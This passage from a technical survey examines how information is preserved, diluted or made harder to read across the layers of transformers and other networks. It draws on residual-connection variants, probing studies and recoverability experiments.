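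Their results on depth are more informative. They measured the effective dimension of each layer, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. It equals the number of directions when all have the same variance and approaches 1 when one dominates. On a task of recognizing paraphrases, it fell from 8.7 in the first layer to 2.0 in the last in a model that reads text in both directions, and from 5.4 to 1.4 in one that reads left to right. The variance became more concentrated, but this need not involve any loss of information, since a single real number can identify every prompt. The drop also complicates FlowNIB's estimates, which divide the information by the square of the effective dimension. With dimensions of 8.7 and 2.0, two layers with equal information would get values that differ by a factor of about 19.

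If concentrating the states helps a model, designing the model to concentrate them should help too. *IBNorm* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the normalization step, in which each layer rescales its activations to mean 0 and variance 1. Before rescaling, IBNorm pulls every activation towards the mean, using a logarithm, a tanh or division by a constant λ. In a 1B Llama model trained from scratch, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 0.205 with the usual method to 0.216 with the tanh version. In a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, it rose from 0.192 to 0.212 with the logarithm version.

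The division version is a useful control because dividing every deviation by the same λ has no effect once the layer rescales to variance 1. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this version is the same as the usual method. It still scored 0.208 in the GPT-2 model, about three quarters of the best version's gain, but achieved only about an eighth of that version's gain in the 1B Llama model. At least some of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than compression, such as the search over settings. The logarithm and the tanh are also strictly increasing, so a later layer could undo them in exact arithmetic.

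Zou and colleagues used the similarity-based estimator of Chang and colleagues and found a better balance between information about the next token and information carried over from the previous layer. They sum this balance over all layers, so the total doesn't show how it varies with depth. But they report that IBNorm lowers the entropy of deep layers on reasoning tasks, where they consider its results weaker, and they suggest keeping ordinary normalization in those layers.

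In these studies, states become more concentrated at a coarse resolution, either over training, as in OLMo2, or with depth, as shown by the falling effective dimension. The results for information about the target differ. Chang and colleagues' estimate falls in the last layers, but in a six-layer network that Kowsher and colleagues trained to forecast time series, the estimate rises with depth as information about the input declines. These two results may not conflict, since the estimators, tasks and architectures differ.

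## Residual connections and the loss of early features

Each layer of a transformer updates the residual stream by the rule

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)).

Here x(l) is the whole stream entering layer l, and f is that layer's computation, including the step that normalizes its input. The x(l) on the right is the skip connection, which may seem to let the embedding reach the last layer without passing through the layers in between.

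That route runs through the stream, however. The full stream is a Markov chain, so the data processing inequality applies just as it does without skip connections.

Skip connections change how much information a layer can destroy. If a layer can write to only r of the residual stream's d dimensions, the skip connection carries the other d − r through unchanged, whereas at most r dimensions would remain without it. A single attention head in Llama-3.1-8B writes to at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions, so it leaves at least 3,968 unchanged, although the 32 heads in a layer can together write to all 4,096.

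A residual layer destroys nothing if f changes slowly enough. Suppose that, for some c below 1,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c |x − x′|

for all x and x′. The two outputs then differ by at least (1 − c)|x − x′|, so different inputs always give different outputs. One can also recover the input from the output y by starting with any guess and repeatedly replacing x with y − f(x), which multiplies the error by at most c each time. Invertible residual networks enforce this limit during training. It is sufficient but not necessary, since f(x) = 3x violates it and loses nothing. Ordinary transformers do not enforce it, though in the idealised theory their streams still identify the prompt.

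An invertible network can still bring two inputs very close together. Fifty layers can shrink the distance between them to 0.5% of its original value when c = 0.1, and to less than 10⁻¹⁵ of that value when c = 0.5.

### Ten noisy nodes

Skip connections would help far more if the layers were noisy. For a plain chain of ten nodes, each with a contraction coefficient of 0.9, the percolation bound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

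Now let the input and every node also feed the node two steps on, and suppose that each node's coefficient for its combined inputs is still 0.9. The percolation model deletes each node with probability 0.1. A path can jump over one missing node but not over two in a row. It therefore reaches the tenth node if that node remains and no two neighbours among the first nine are missing. Let a(n) be the probability that a row of n nodes has no two neighbours missing. Either the last node remains, or it is missing and the one before it remains, so

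a(n) = 0.9 a(n−1) + 0.09 a(n−2), with a(0) = a(1) = 1.

This gives a(9) = 0.928, so the bound is 0.9 × 0.928, or about 0.84. With fifty nodes, the bound is 0.005 for the plain chain and 0.58 with the skips.

These are upper bounds, and the information that arrives may be much less. Single nodes no longer form a Markov chain, because node 5 now depends on node 3 as well as node 4, but pairs of neighbouring nodes do form one. The bound for the last pair is a(10), or 0.92.

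A transformer generating text has almost no such noise. Apart from rounding, its layers are deterministic, so every coefficient and both bounds equal 1. Early features can still become harder to use, mainly because the outputs of later layers can dilute, overwrite or interfere with them.

### A shrinking share of the stream

Suppose the embedding and all later outputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. After 64 outputs are added, the residual stream has length √65, or about 8.06, and the embedding accounts for 1/65 of its squared length, about 1.5%. If the 64 outputs all pointed in the same direction, still at right angles to the embedding, the embedding's share would be about 0.02%. In *Attention Residuals*, the Kimi Team (2026) calls this dilution and argues that it forces later layers to produce increasingly large outputs to have any influence.

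Dilution doesn't necessarily lose information. Suppose the embedding stores one bit as +1 or −1 along some direction, and no later layer writes to that direction. Layers read a normalized copy of the stream, and if normalization rescales it to length 1, the bit shrinks to ±0.124 after 64 outputs are added. Multiplying by 8.06 restores it exactly, so the mutual information is still one bit. But if reading adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best guess of the bit is wrong 11% of the time, whereas it was almost never wrong before the outputs were added.

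Rounding can turn dilution into a loss of information. The bfloat16 format stores small numbers with about the same relative precision as large ones, so shrinking a value loses little information by itself. But suppose a coordinate stores a bit as ±0.001 and a later layer adds 1 to it. The results, 1.001 and 0.999, both round to 1, and the bit is lost unless the residual stream has another copy.

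Accumulation also makes it hard to judge how much each layer contributes. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the streams at different layers are. If every layer adds an equally large and completely new output, the streams after 16 and 32 layers still have a similarity of 1/2. They combined the similarities into an effective depth, which is 1 if all the streams are alike and L if all L are unrelated. Completely new outputs give

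2L/(L + 1),

which is below 2 for any number of layers. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they tested scored even lower, by 20% to 44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to correlations between the layers' outputs, and they warn that a low score does not show that a model wastes its depth.

### Overwriting and interference

A layer can also remove something from the stream by writing its negative. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Llama 3.1 70B by measuring the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the stream it is added to. On ten mathematics word problems, the cosine was near zero at the first layer and then mostly positive for a while. It was largely negative through the rest of the first half, which suggests erasure, and turned positive around the middle, which suggests that later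 layers strengthen what is already there. At about the same depth, the outputs also shrank sharply relative to the stream.

The cosine between a layer's output and the residual stream is a rough guide to lost information. If the stream is x, an output of −x/2 has a cosine of −1 but only halves the stream. If the stream is (1, 1), an output of (−1, 1) has a cosine of zero but erases the first coordinate. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that this test can be misleading when a layer erases one feature while writing another.

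They also tested how far into the network the model uses each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream at one position with an uninformative average. On an arithmetic question, this changed the answer substantially only when done in the first half of the network. The information at that position may still be present in the second half, but the answer hardly depends on it there. Skipping layers in the second half of the 70B model likewise had little effect on predictions for later tokens, although those layers mattered for the current prediction.

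Interference occurs when a model stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64. Suppose a linear reader with a threshold of 1/2 detects one feature, which contributes 1 along its direction when active and 0 otherwise. Forty other active features add an error of about 0.1, which almost never leads to a wrong answer. Four hundred add about 0.31, and the reader is then wrong 5.5% of the time.

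A nonlinear reader with access to all the directions could often do better, because interference rarely makes two combinations of features identical. One exception is three features in a plane, at 120° to one another, which add up to zero both when all three are active and when none is. If each is active half the time, independently, this collision loses a quarter of a bit of the original three bits. Changing one of the angles slightly would separate the two cases.

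### Direct access to earlier outputs

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 give later layers a way around the accumulated sum. In Attention Residuals, the input to layer l is a weighted average of the embedding v₀ and all earlier outputs vᵢ:

h(l) = Σ αᵢ vᵢ.

Each layer has a learned vector, and the weight αᵢ depends on how well that vector matches a normalized copy of vᵢ. The weights are positive, sum to 1 and can vary from token to token. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within each block of layers, then takes a weighted combination of the block sums and the embedding.

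The Kimi Team estimate that the block version reaches the same loss as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computation. They also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored higher than the same model with ordinary residual connections on a set of difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond, 44.4 versus 36.9), on mathematics (57.1 versus 53.5), and on the general-knowledge test MMLU (74.6 versus 73.5). Both models scored 52.2 on a harder version of MMLU.

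Their comparison of smaller models helps to separate the possible reasons for the gain.

| What each layer receives | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 1.766 |
| All earlier outputs, with fixed weights (DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| The last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| The embedding and the sum of all earlier outputs | 1.757 |
| The embedding and sums over blocks of four layers | 1.746 |
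| The embedding and every earlier output | 1.737 |

The weights depend on the input in every row except the first two. This dependence appears to matter, because DenseFormer gives each layer access to every earlier output but uses fixed weights, and it gains nothing. However, a version of Attention Residuals with fixed weights reached 1.749, achieving more than half of the full gain. Its formula is nearly the same as DenseFormer's, so implementation details must matter as well.

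*Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each attention head use keys and values from earlier layers at the same token position, alongside the usual ones from other positions. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the average score on ten tasks by 2.11 percentage points and increased computation by 3.7%.

### Several streams in parallel

*Hyper-Connections* (2024) replaced the single residual stream with n parallel ones. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to all of them in learned proportions, while a learned n × n matrix mixes the streams. Each state of the Markov chain now consists of all n streams together.

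Without limits on the mixing matrices, their product can greatly amplify the signal. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed amplification of up to 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters. They constrained every matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column summing to 1, which reduced the maximum amplification to about 1.6. With four streams, the constrained model scored 51.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), compared with 48.9 for the unconstrained version and 43.8 for ordinary residual connections. On MMLU, the scores were 63.4, 63.0 and 59.0. Training the constrained model took 6.7% longer than training with ordinary connections.

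The constraint limits how much the extra streams can retain from early layers. Li, Sha and Yang (2026) proved in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that the mean of the streams behaves exactly like an ordinary residual stream, while mixing shrinks the differences between them. If every entry of the n × n mixing matrix is at least δ, each layer multiplies the differences by at most 1 − nδ. For four streams and δ = 0.02, this factor is 0.92, so at most about 8% of an early difference remains after thirty layers. In the model that Xie and colleagues trained, all entries of the combined mixing matrix over thirty or more layers were between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the 0.25 that would average the four streams equally. Information from early layers therefore reaches late ones almost entirely through the mean.

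This resembles the contraction of a noisy channel, but it shrinks the signal without reducing its mutual information. Suppose two streams each keep 95% of their own content at every layer and take 5% from the other. Each layer multiplies their difference by 0.9, so ten layers leave 0.35 of it, the same as for the chain of ten noisy nodes. But the mixing adds no noise, so a later layer could recover the original difference by multiplying what remains by 2.9.

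Parallel streams can also be combined with attention over depth. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) create several versions of each earlier layer's output by mixing in the outputs at preceding tokens, then apply attention over the layers separately for each version. They estimate that this improves a model as much as training an ordinary one 1.58 times as long, compared with 1.35 times for Attention Residuals and 1.30 for constrained Hyper-Connections. They also report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses constrained Hyper-Connections and Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, both at the trillion-parameter scale.

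### A stream that stays near its early state

In most of these studies, better scores are the main evidence that models need early information. Alimaskina, Kazarian and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how a model uses it in *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models*. They trained masked diffusion models, which fill in many hidden words at once using the visible words on both sides. The models had 337 million parameters and one to four constrained streams. Two streams reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the hidden words, by 5.71% relative to ordinary residual connections. A third or fourth stream reduced it by only about another 0.5%.

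In the two-stream model, one stream changed little after the first of the sixteen blocks, while the other kept changing. Between the second and ninth blocks, the layers took only 6% of their input from the stable stream and wrote only 3% of their output to it, but late layers began to read from it again.

Alimaskina and colleagues tested whether the preserved stream still held its early content by replacing its state in the ninth block with its state from the end of the first. This increased the loss by only 0.006 at visible positions and 0.004 at hidden ones. For comparison, the 5.71% fall in perplexity corresponds to a loss reduction of 0.059. Swapping the preserved states between positions did much more damage, so the model relies on the early state of the particular word at each position.

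A second experiment traced how information moves from a visible word to the position of a hidden word that the model must predict. Hiding the visible word as well made the prediction worse. Restoring the original residual stream at the predicted word's position recovered 5.9% of the lost accuracy when done in the second block and 88.9% in the ninth. By the ninth block, most of the useful information about the visible word had reached that position.

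Finally, they copied one stream over the other at visible positions late in the network. Keeping only the preserved stream increased the loss by 0.010, while keeping only the evolving one increased it by 0.148. The late layers therefore use the early content, and the evolving stream is a poor substitute for it. However, this model was trained with two streams, so the result does not show that an ordinary model would lose the same content. The pattern is also weaker in models that predict text from left to right. In a two-stream model of that kind, layers at every depth read from both streams.

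### Lost or hard to reach?

The Kimi Team list "irreversible loss" among the drawbacks of ordinary residual connections, since deeper layers cannot selectively recover what the sum has lost. A sum can lose information about its parts. For example, if two layers each write +1 or −1 to the same coordinate, a total of 0 does not show which layer wrote +1. But each layer's output is a function of the embeddings, so if the full stream still identifies the prompt, as it does in the idealised theory, anyone who can decode the prompt from the stream can recompute every earlier output.

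Attention Residuals keeps the embeddings available at every layer, so the complete state it carries forward cannot lose any information about the prompt. In principle, an ordinary residual stream need not lose any either, so how easily a layer can get at the information better explains the difference in performance. The table of losses supports this. The version that receives the last eight outputs and the embedding also has the whole prompt available, but its loss is only 0.002 lower than an ordinary stream's. It lacks direct access to the results of distant layers and would have to compute them again.

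A more specific test involves value vectors, which an attention head copies from one position to another and a standard transformer computes from the residual stream. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, computed them from the original token embedding instead, in the last four layers of a twelve-layer model. The loss fell from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte of text. Adding the usual value vectors back gave no further improvement. In a separate experiment, reusing the first layer's value vectors in all twelve layers raised the loss to 0.872, so early layers need values that reflect context.

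Because these vectors depend only on the token's identity, the final design stores them in a table and looks them up. With 780 million parameters, this design improved accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50.4% to 52.1%. In the idealised theory, the stream already identifies every token, so the table adds no information about the prompt. It provides a clean copy of the token's identity, which a layer would otherwise have to separate from everything added to the stream since.

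Better access may not explain all of the gains. The Kimi Team found that their design also keeps the layers' outputs from growing with depth and distributes the training signal more evenly across layers, and either effect alone could improve learning. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that access is not the full explanation. Its design has several streams, and each new output replaces a fraction of each stream's existing content. With one of the initial settings, this fraction is about 5%, so 21 updates leave 36% of a stream's starting content. Yet in a model with 770 million parameters, the best version reached a loss of 2.586, slightly lower than the 2.592 of Attention Residuals with access to every earlier output. Ordinary residual connections reached 2.621.

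## What probes can read at each depth

A linear probe for the correct label usually gets more accurate with depth. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* credits this finding to Alain and Bengio, who trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks. Yet the data processing inequality implies that a later layer cannot contain more information about the label than an earlier one.

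As in the XOR example, later layers can make a label easier for a linear probe to read without adding information. Even a probe whose form suits the task perfectly can do better on later layers, because it has to learn from a limited number of examples.

### Fewer dimensions to learn from

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyzed the case of two equally likely classes. Each input is a d-dimensional vector, μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each dimension. The best possible rule chooses whichever of μ and −μ is nearer to the input. It errs with probability Q(√S), where S = |μ|²/σ² and Q is the Gaussian tail probability, and no processing of the input can lower this error probability.

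A real classifier does not know μ and must estimate the two centres by averaging N labelled examples of each class. In high dimensions, its error is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4SN²))).

Projecting the input onto k < d dimensions, chosen so that μ keeps its full length, replaces d with k in the formula, so the error falls for every finite N. With S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, the classifier's error is 26% in 2,000 dimensions, 20% after a projection onto 1,000 and 9% after a projection onto 100. The lowest possible error is 6.7% in all three cases.

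The projection leaves the mutual information with the label unchanged, because the best rule uses only the component of the input along μ, which the projection preserves. The other dimensions only add errors to the estimated centres. Turgeman and Tirer also show how to learn such a projection from unlabelled data.

They found the same pattern in real networks when they trained image classifiers on noisy photographs, with and without a denoising network in front. Denoising reduced the error, and the relative gain was largest for training sets of intermediate size. The denoiser had been trained on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw, so the gain could have come from that extra data, but a denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results. Compressing each noisy image into 256 numbers before classifying it also helped. The layers of a pre-trained network can help a probe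 in the same way, since they were trained on far more data than the probe will be.

No later layer can hold more information about the input than the first, but a later layer can still be the best one to read from. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, tested this with robots. They froze a vision-language model and trained a controller to choose the robot's movements from the states of a single layer, repeating this for every layer. Across three models and two sets of simulated tasks, the best layer was never the deepest, and it varied widely. With one 28-layer model, the robot succeeded most often when the controller read layer 3 on one set of tasks (76.8%, against 55.6% for the last layer) and layer 16 on the other (64.7%, against 36.0%).

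Liu and colleagues also trained a small network to pick out which of several inputs belonged with a given action. Its score is a lower bound on the mutual information between the layer and the action. The mutual information itself can never rise with depth, but the score rose and fell, and it tracked the robot's success closely in most settings, with rank correlations from 0.36 to 0.94. The score is therefore better read as an estimate of usable information. They also combined several layers. A combination holds no more information than its shallowest layer, because the other layers are functions of that one, and it did worse than the best single layer in 47 of 54 cases.

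### A yes-or-no question about an image

When a model answers in one word, it is easy to separate the information it needs for the answer from the other information it keeps. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present, so the reply carried at most one bit.

Fedzechkina and colleagues mainly used 2,400 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, each with three to ten objects that vary in shape, colour, material and size. The question described the target object with just enough words to single it out, such as "yellow sphere". They also made copies of each image with varying amounts of blur or random noise. Enough noise changed the models' answers from "yes" to "no", so noise is relevant to the answer, unlike the size of a sphere. A second dataset, MSCOCO, provided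 ordinary photographs.

They trained probes, mostly linear, on three kinds of representation at the point where the model produces its answer:

- The hidden state, meaning the residual stream at whichever layer worked best.
- A tuned-lens trajectory. The tuned lens learns, for each layer, a linear map with an added constant that turns the residual stream into a guess at the model's final output. The trajectory records the guessed scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer.
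- The top k logits. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes. L is the number of layers, which ranged from 33 to 41 across the three models. The last column is the average error in the number of background objects, so lower is better.

| What the probe reads | Noise type | Target colour | Target shape | Target material | Target size | Background count error |
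|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chance) | 33% | 12% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Hidden state | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory | 100% | 62% | 93% | 69% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 37% | 14% | 37% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top L logits | 90% | 84% | 87% | 62% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 2L logits | 98% | 85% | 98% | 71% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Top 15L logits | 100% | 85% | 100% | 82% | 87% | 0.84 |
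| Only 20 logits visible per answer | 83% | 48% | 64% | 61% | 67% | 1.55 |

The hidden state keeps a lot of information that the question didn't ask for. Fedzechkina and colleagues call probe accuracy near-ceiling for almost every attribute, which is right for noise type and target shape but overstates the results for the background. The Qwen probe scored between 65% and 87% on the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of the other objects, where chance is 50%.

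They also say that the top two logits, for "yes" and "no", predict noise with high accuracy, but the results are weaker than that. Across the three models, probes identified the type of noise 37% to 51% of the time and explained less than a quarter of the variation in its strength. The probes recovered almost nothing about the target and were at chance on the background attributes.

As the number of logits grows, probes recover the target's properties first, then some of the background. Even with 15L logits, the Qwen probe remained at chance on two of the four background attributes. In the photographs, when the question was about something else, probes could tell whether a person was present with 93% to 94% accuracy from hidden states, 50% from two logits, and 90% to 92% from several hundred.

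Some of this information may come from the question rather than the image. The question always names the target's shape, which may be why probes read it perfectly from the hidden state. For colour, material and size, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared cases where the question mentioned the target's attribute with cases where it didn't. Probes did better on the mentioned attributes, but they also beat chance on the unmentioned ones, even from the dozen or so logits for variants of "yes" and "no", so information about those attributes must have come from the image.

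Depth has little to do with this loss. The best hidden state was usually at an intermediate layer, but the last layer did about as well. The final step computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which gives far more numbers than the state has dimensions, so the full set of logits generally determines the normalised state. Most of the loss occurs because an observer sees only a few of the logits. The study used the same k tokens for every image, so the top k logits are k fixed linear measurements of the final state, and a larger k reveals more of that state.

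This matters for privacy because some companies let users see the top 20 logits. When probes used only those logits, their accuracy fell but stayed above chance for many attributes that the question did not mention. In tests on two attributes, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond around 5,000.

### How much of its input a layer passes on

A network trained only to name objects has less reason to keep the rest of the image. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability* measures this loss one layer at a time in nine convolutional networks. At each layer, it takes the small patch of input that the filters read at one position and trains a linear decoder to reconstruct that patch from the layer's output there. Recoverability is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder explains,

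R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the patch),

measured on images that played no part in training the decoder.

In seven of the nine networks, among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, recoverability fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 at the second-to-last layer to 0.79 at the last.

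Each score is relative to that layer's own input, so multiplying the scores does not give the share of the original image that remains. The scores also describe only a single output position. A layer with 3 × 3 filters and 512 channels in and out turns a patch of 4,608 numbers into 512, but neighbouring outputs draw on most of the same numbers. If the filters move one pixel at a time, the layer's whole output is as large as its input, and a decoder that read all of it might recover far more.

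Depth is a poor predictor of recoverability in some networks. In ResNet50, which alternates between different kinds of layers, the rank correlation between depth and recoverability is only −0.28. Effective compression is a more consistent predictor, with correlations from −0.55 to −0.91. It is the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. When this ratio is below 1, the layer has enough output channels to represent nearly all the variation in its input, and recoverability is close to 1 at any depth.

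Four layers of ResNet50 with identical dimensions make the point well.

| Layer | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

A layer can have high recoverability because earlier layers have left little information for it to lose. The last layer of a VGG16 network trained to distinguish 10 classes had a recoverability of 0.98, compared with 0.75 for a network trained on 100 classes. Replacing the trained weights with random ones barely changed the average difference between the two networks, so the difference came from the inputs these layers received.

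The study replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture. It gave the new layer the same patches and trained a new decoder. Averaged over layers, decoders recovered less from trained layers than from random ones in 10 of 13 models, but the gap was small, ranging from −0.103 to +0.039. Most of the loss therefore comes from the layer's shape and the patches it receives.

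Training can have opposing effects on recoverability that mostly cancel, leaving a small average gap. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Giving a random layer the trained layer's directions raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models. Giving it the trained layer's amounts of stretching lowered recoverability in all 13, as did matching how often each trained unit is active. In ResNet50, these three changes shifted recoverability by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall effect of training was −0.003.

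An older method traces the loss to individual pixels. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) finds the most noise that can be added to each pixel while keeping a layer's representation within a small distance of its original value. If a pixel can take a lot of noise, it has little influence on the representation. The pixels could take more noise when the representation came from a deeper layer, and networks that discarded the background more strongly than the object tended to classify more accurately. Because the method doesn't count changes within the permitted distance, it too measures which differences a network keeps large.

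### Words, grammar and meaning

In language models, the easiest feature to follow is the identity of the current token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, each to predict either the current token or one nearby. At most positions, probes could still identify the current token in later layers. But at the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it.

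Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure. They suggest that the model is replacing arbitrary fragments with a representation of the whole. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which indicates much about the word's meaning. They then tried to use the drop in accuracy to find a model's own vocabulary. On Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences this method picked out in Llama-2-7b were names or multi-token words, compared with only 5% in Llama-3-8b.

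Prompts can be recovered exactly from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the tokens' identities remain there in a form linear probes cannot read. "Erasure" is therefore probably too strong a word for a linear probe's failure to identify them.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared word identity with grammar in 25 models and six languages. One set of probes predicted a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, linear probes identified the dictionary form 80% to 100% of the time in early layers and less often in later ones. In Turkish, accuracy for the dictionary form, averaged over models, fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy for inflection stayed near 90% to 100% at every depth in English and was only slightly lower in Turkish.

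Inflection is only one part of syntax. Fedzechkina and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes recovered whole parse trees. Studies of the older model BERT found syntactic information mainly in its middle layers.

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes read token identity best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The information that became readable again must have been present in the complete residual stream at the middle layers, even though a linear probe could not read it there.

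Rizwan and colleagues also tested how well each layer's states captured meaning, using them to classify texts and judge the similarity of sentences. Scores improved from the early layers to the middle ones, dipped roughly where token identity was hardest to read, and recovered near the top. Scores for ranking search results showed no such dip, and scores for grouping texts by topic generally improved with depth. Skean and colleagues had argued in 2025 that representations are strongest in these compressed middle layers, so where they peak seems to depend on the models and tasks.

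Wording also still affects the later layers. Rizwan and colleagues compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a third sentence that shared most of its words but meant something else. In the models' states, the third sentence was often closer to the original than the paraphrase was. This error became less common in later layers but never disappeared, and it occurred even in models trained to compare meanings when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

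On this evidence, the features that stay easy to read are those needed for later computation, such as the class of an image, the object a question is about or the tense of a verb. Exact tokens and fine visual detail become harder to read. The comparison between word identity and inflection is not entirely fair, because a probe must choose among thousands of dictionary forms but only a few inflections. Li and Subramani acknowledge this and found that rare words accounted for most of the errors.

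### How powerful should a probe be?

All these curves depend on the probe. In the photographs, a linear probe on Qwen's tuned-lens trajectory detected an unmentioned person 75% of the time, while a small convolutional network detected one 90% of the time from the same trajectory. Advocates of minimal probes, such as Alain and Bengio, want a probe too simple to solve the task by itself, so that its success reflects the representation.

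Pimentel and colleagues are right to prefer the most powerful probe for estimating total information, because a probe's output is a function of the representation and cannot contain information that the representation lacks. But such a probe would be no use for comparing layers. In the idealised theory, every layer's residual stream identifies the prompt, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the text, work out any property from it, and be equally accurate at every layer. A curve that rises or falls with depth shows what a particular kind of probe can extract after a particular amount of training. It is informative only if that kind of probe is interesting in itself. Linear probes are a good candidate, because each layer of a transformer begins by applying linear maps to the normalised stream.

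Strong probes also pose a practical problem because they can memorise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, the control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If "dog" always has label 7, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

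In Li and Subramani's study, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for dictionary forms. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early success with dictionary forms. But a word's spelling almost determines its dictionary form, so the real task depends on looking up words nearly as much as the control task does. Low selectivity is therefore hard to avoid and does not show that the representation lacks the dictionary form. Small nonlinear probes scored slightly higher than linear ones on the real task but were less selective, which suggests that some of their advantage came from memorisation.

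In the image study, by contrast, the decoders were too weak. The study required in advance that making a wide decoder four times wider change R² by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases. Only 63% passed, and all the failures were in layers with an effective compression of 1 or more. The low scores in deep layers are therefore lower bounds on what a decoder could recover. The comparison with random weights is more reliable, because the difference had the same sign for linear and very wide decoders in 18 of 20 layers.

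Even a well-controlled probe may detect something other than the feature it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that relies on word frequency, which correlates with part of speech.

### Readable but not used

Elazar and colleagues directly tested whether a model uses a feature by removing the directions from which a probe reads it and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a probe's accuracy need not match the feature's importance to the task.

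Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes can read with what the model uses at each layer of a vision transformer that counts objects. The model divides an image into patches and adds a summary token, CLS, which determines the answer. To find out which states the model uses, they copied the state at one position from a run on one image into a run on another. Suppose the first image contains objects A and B, and the second only A. In the middle layers, copying A's state from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although linear probes read the count poorly from such states. By the last layers, probes read the count correctly from object patches more than 90% of the time, but copying those states no longer affected the answer.

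The CLS token showed the reverse pattern. Probes read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing to CLS in the middle layers and overrides the copied state. With more objects, copying object patches often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it, so their states seem to contain a rough indication of the count that the model uses. This would partly explain why probes read the count from them poorly.

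A language model can likewise fail to use information that a probe reads easily. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9% of cases where the model had given a wrong one, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a 32-layer model that handles both images and text. A probe scored 100% at every layer of that model, but intervening along a related direction had by far its clearest effect at layer 5, so the probe's accuracy did not indicate where to intervene.

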